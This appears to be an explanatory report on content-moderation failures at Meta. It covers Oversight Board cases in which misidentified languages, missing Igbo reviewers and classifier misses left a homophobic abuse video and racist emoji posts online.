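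There were many reports of wrongly hidden posts, but they don't give a rate either. Human Rights Watch (2023) reviewed 1,050 cases of online censorship from more than 60 countries and cautioned that they were not necessarily representative. 7amleh, a Palestinian digital rights group, received over 1,400 reports after the attack, compared with 1,100 in all of 2022, according to the Columbia Journalism Review. These collections don't show how much the threshold contributed, as opposed to the rules, user reports or a larger number of posts about the war.

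### Posts in a language the system misidentified

Moderation can fail before any model judges whether a post is harmful. In December 2023 a Facebook user in Nigeria posted a video of two bleeding, frightened men. One of them, apparently under duress, gave his name and said in Igbo that people had beaten him for having sex with another man. Nigeria criminalises same-sex relationships. The user's English caption mocked the men.

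The video drew over 3.6 million views, and 92 users reported it a total of 112 times. Three reviewers each decided that it broke no rules. It stayed up for about five months, until the Oversight Board asked about it, and the Board then found further copies. The Oversight Board's *Homophobic Violence in West Africa* traces much of what went wrong:

- Software classed the post as English because of the caption and sent it to English-speaking reviewers.
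- Meta had no Igbo-speaking reviewers for routine moderation, because it considered demand too low, although tens of millions of people speak the language.
- The reviewers apparently checked the video against only one rule, on bullying, and missed the four that it broke.

A lack of staff and the choice of which languages to support mattered here as much as the software's mistake. The English caption called the men's situation "funny", so a careful reviewer who did not know Igbo might still have removed the post. The Board found that leaving the video up put the men at immediate risk, but it did not report that anyone attacked them as a result.

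*Emojis Targeting Black People* (2026), the Oversight Board's February decision on two racist posts, describes a clearer case of automated detection failing. In May 2025 a user in Brazil posted a video, dubbed in Portuguese, that used a film scene and a monkey emoji to compare Black footballers to monkeys. On Instagram, someone commented on an Irish video condemning racism, using the same emoji for Black people and looking forward to "glorious fun" in the street. Meta's software flagged both as possible violations. It then classified the Brazilian post as harmless, and it took no action on the Irish comment because it could not confidently identify the language as English.

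Twelve users reported the first post and 62 reported the second, but Meta didn't prioritize the reports. A fault in its tools sent the Brazilian post to a reviewer who didn't know Portuguese. Human reviewers also left both posts up on appeal, and Meta removed them only in July, after the Board selected the cases.

Meta's policies also made misses like these more likely. Meta told the Board that it has relied more on reports since January 2025 and that its classifiers prioritize removing only explicit hateful conduct, to avoid wrongful removals. It now uses large language models as a second opinion, mainly on posts already flagged for removal. This can prevent wrongful removals but can't catch a post that the first classifier passed as harmless.

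A lower threshold might have caught the Brazilian post if its score was close to the cut-off. It would not have helped with the Irish comment, which the software did not act on because it could not confidently identify the language.
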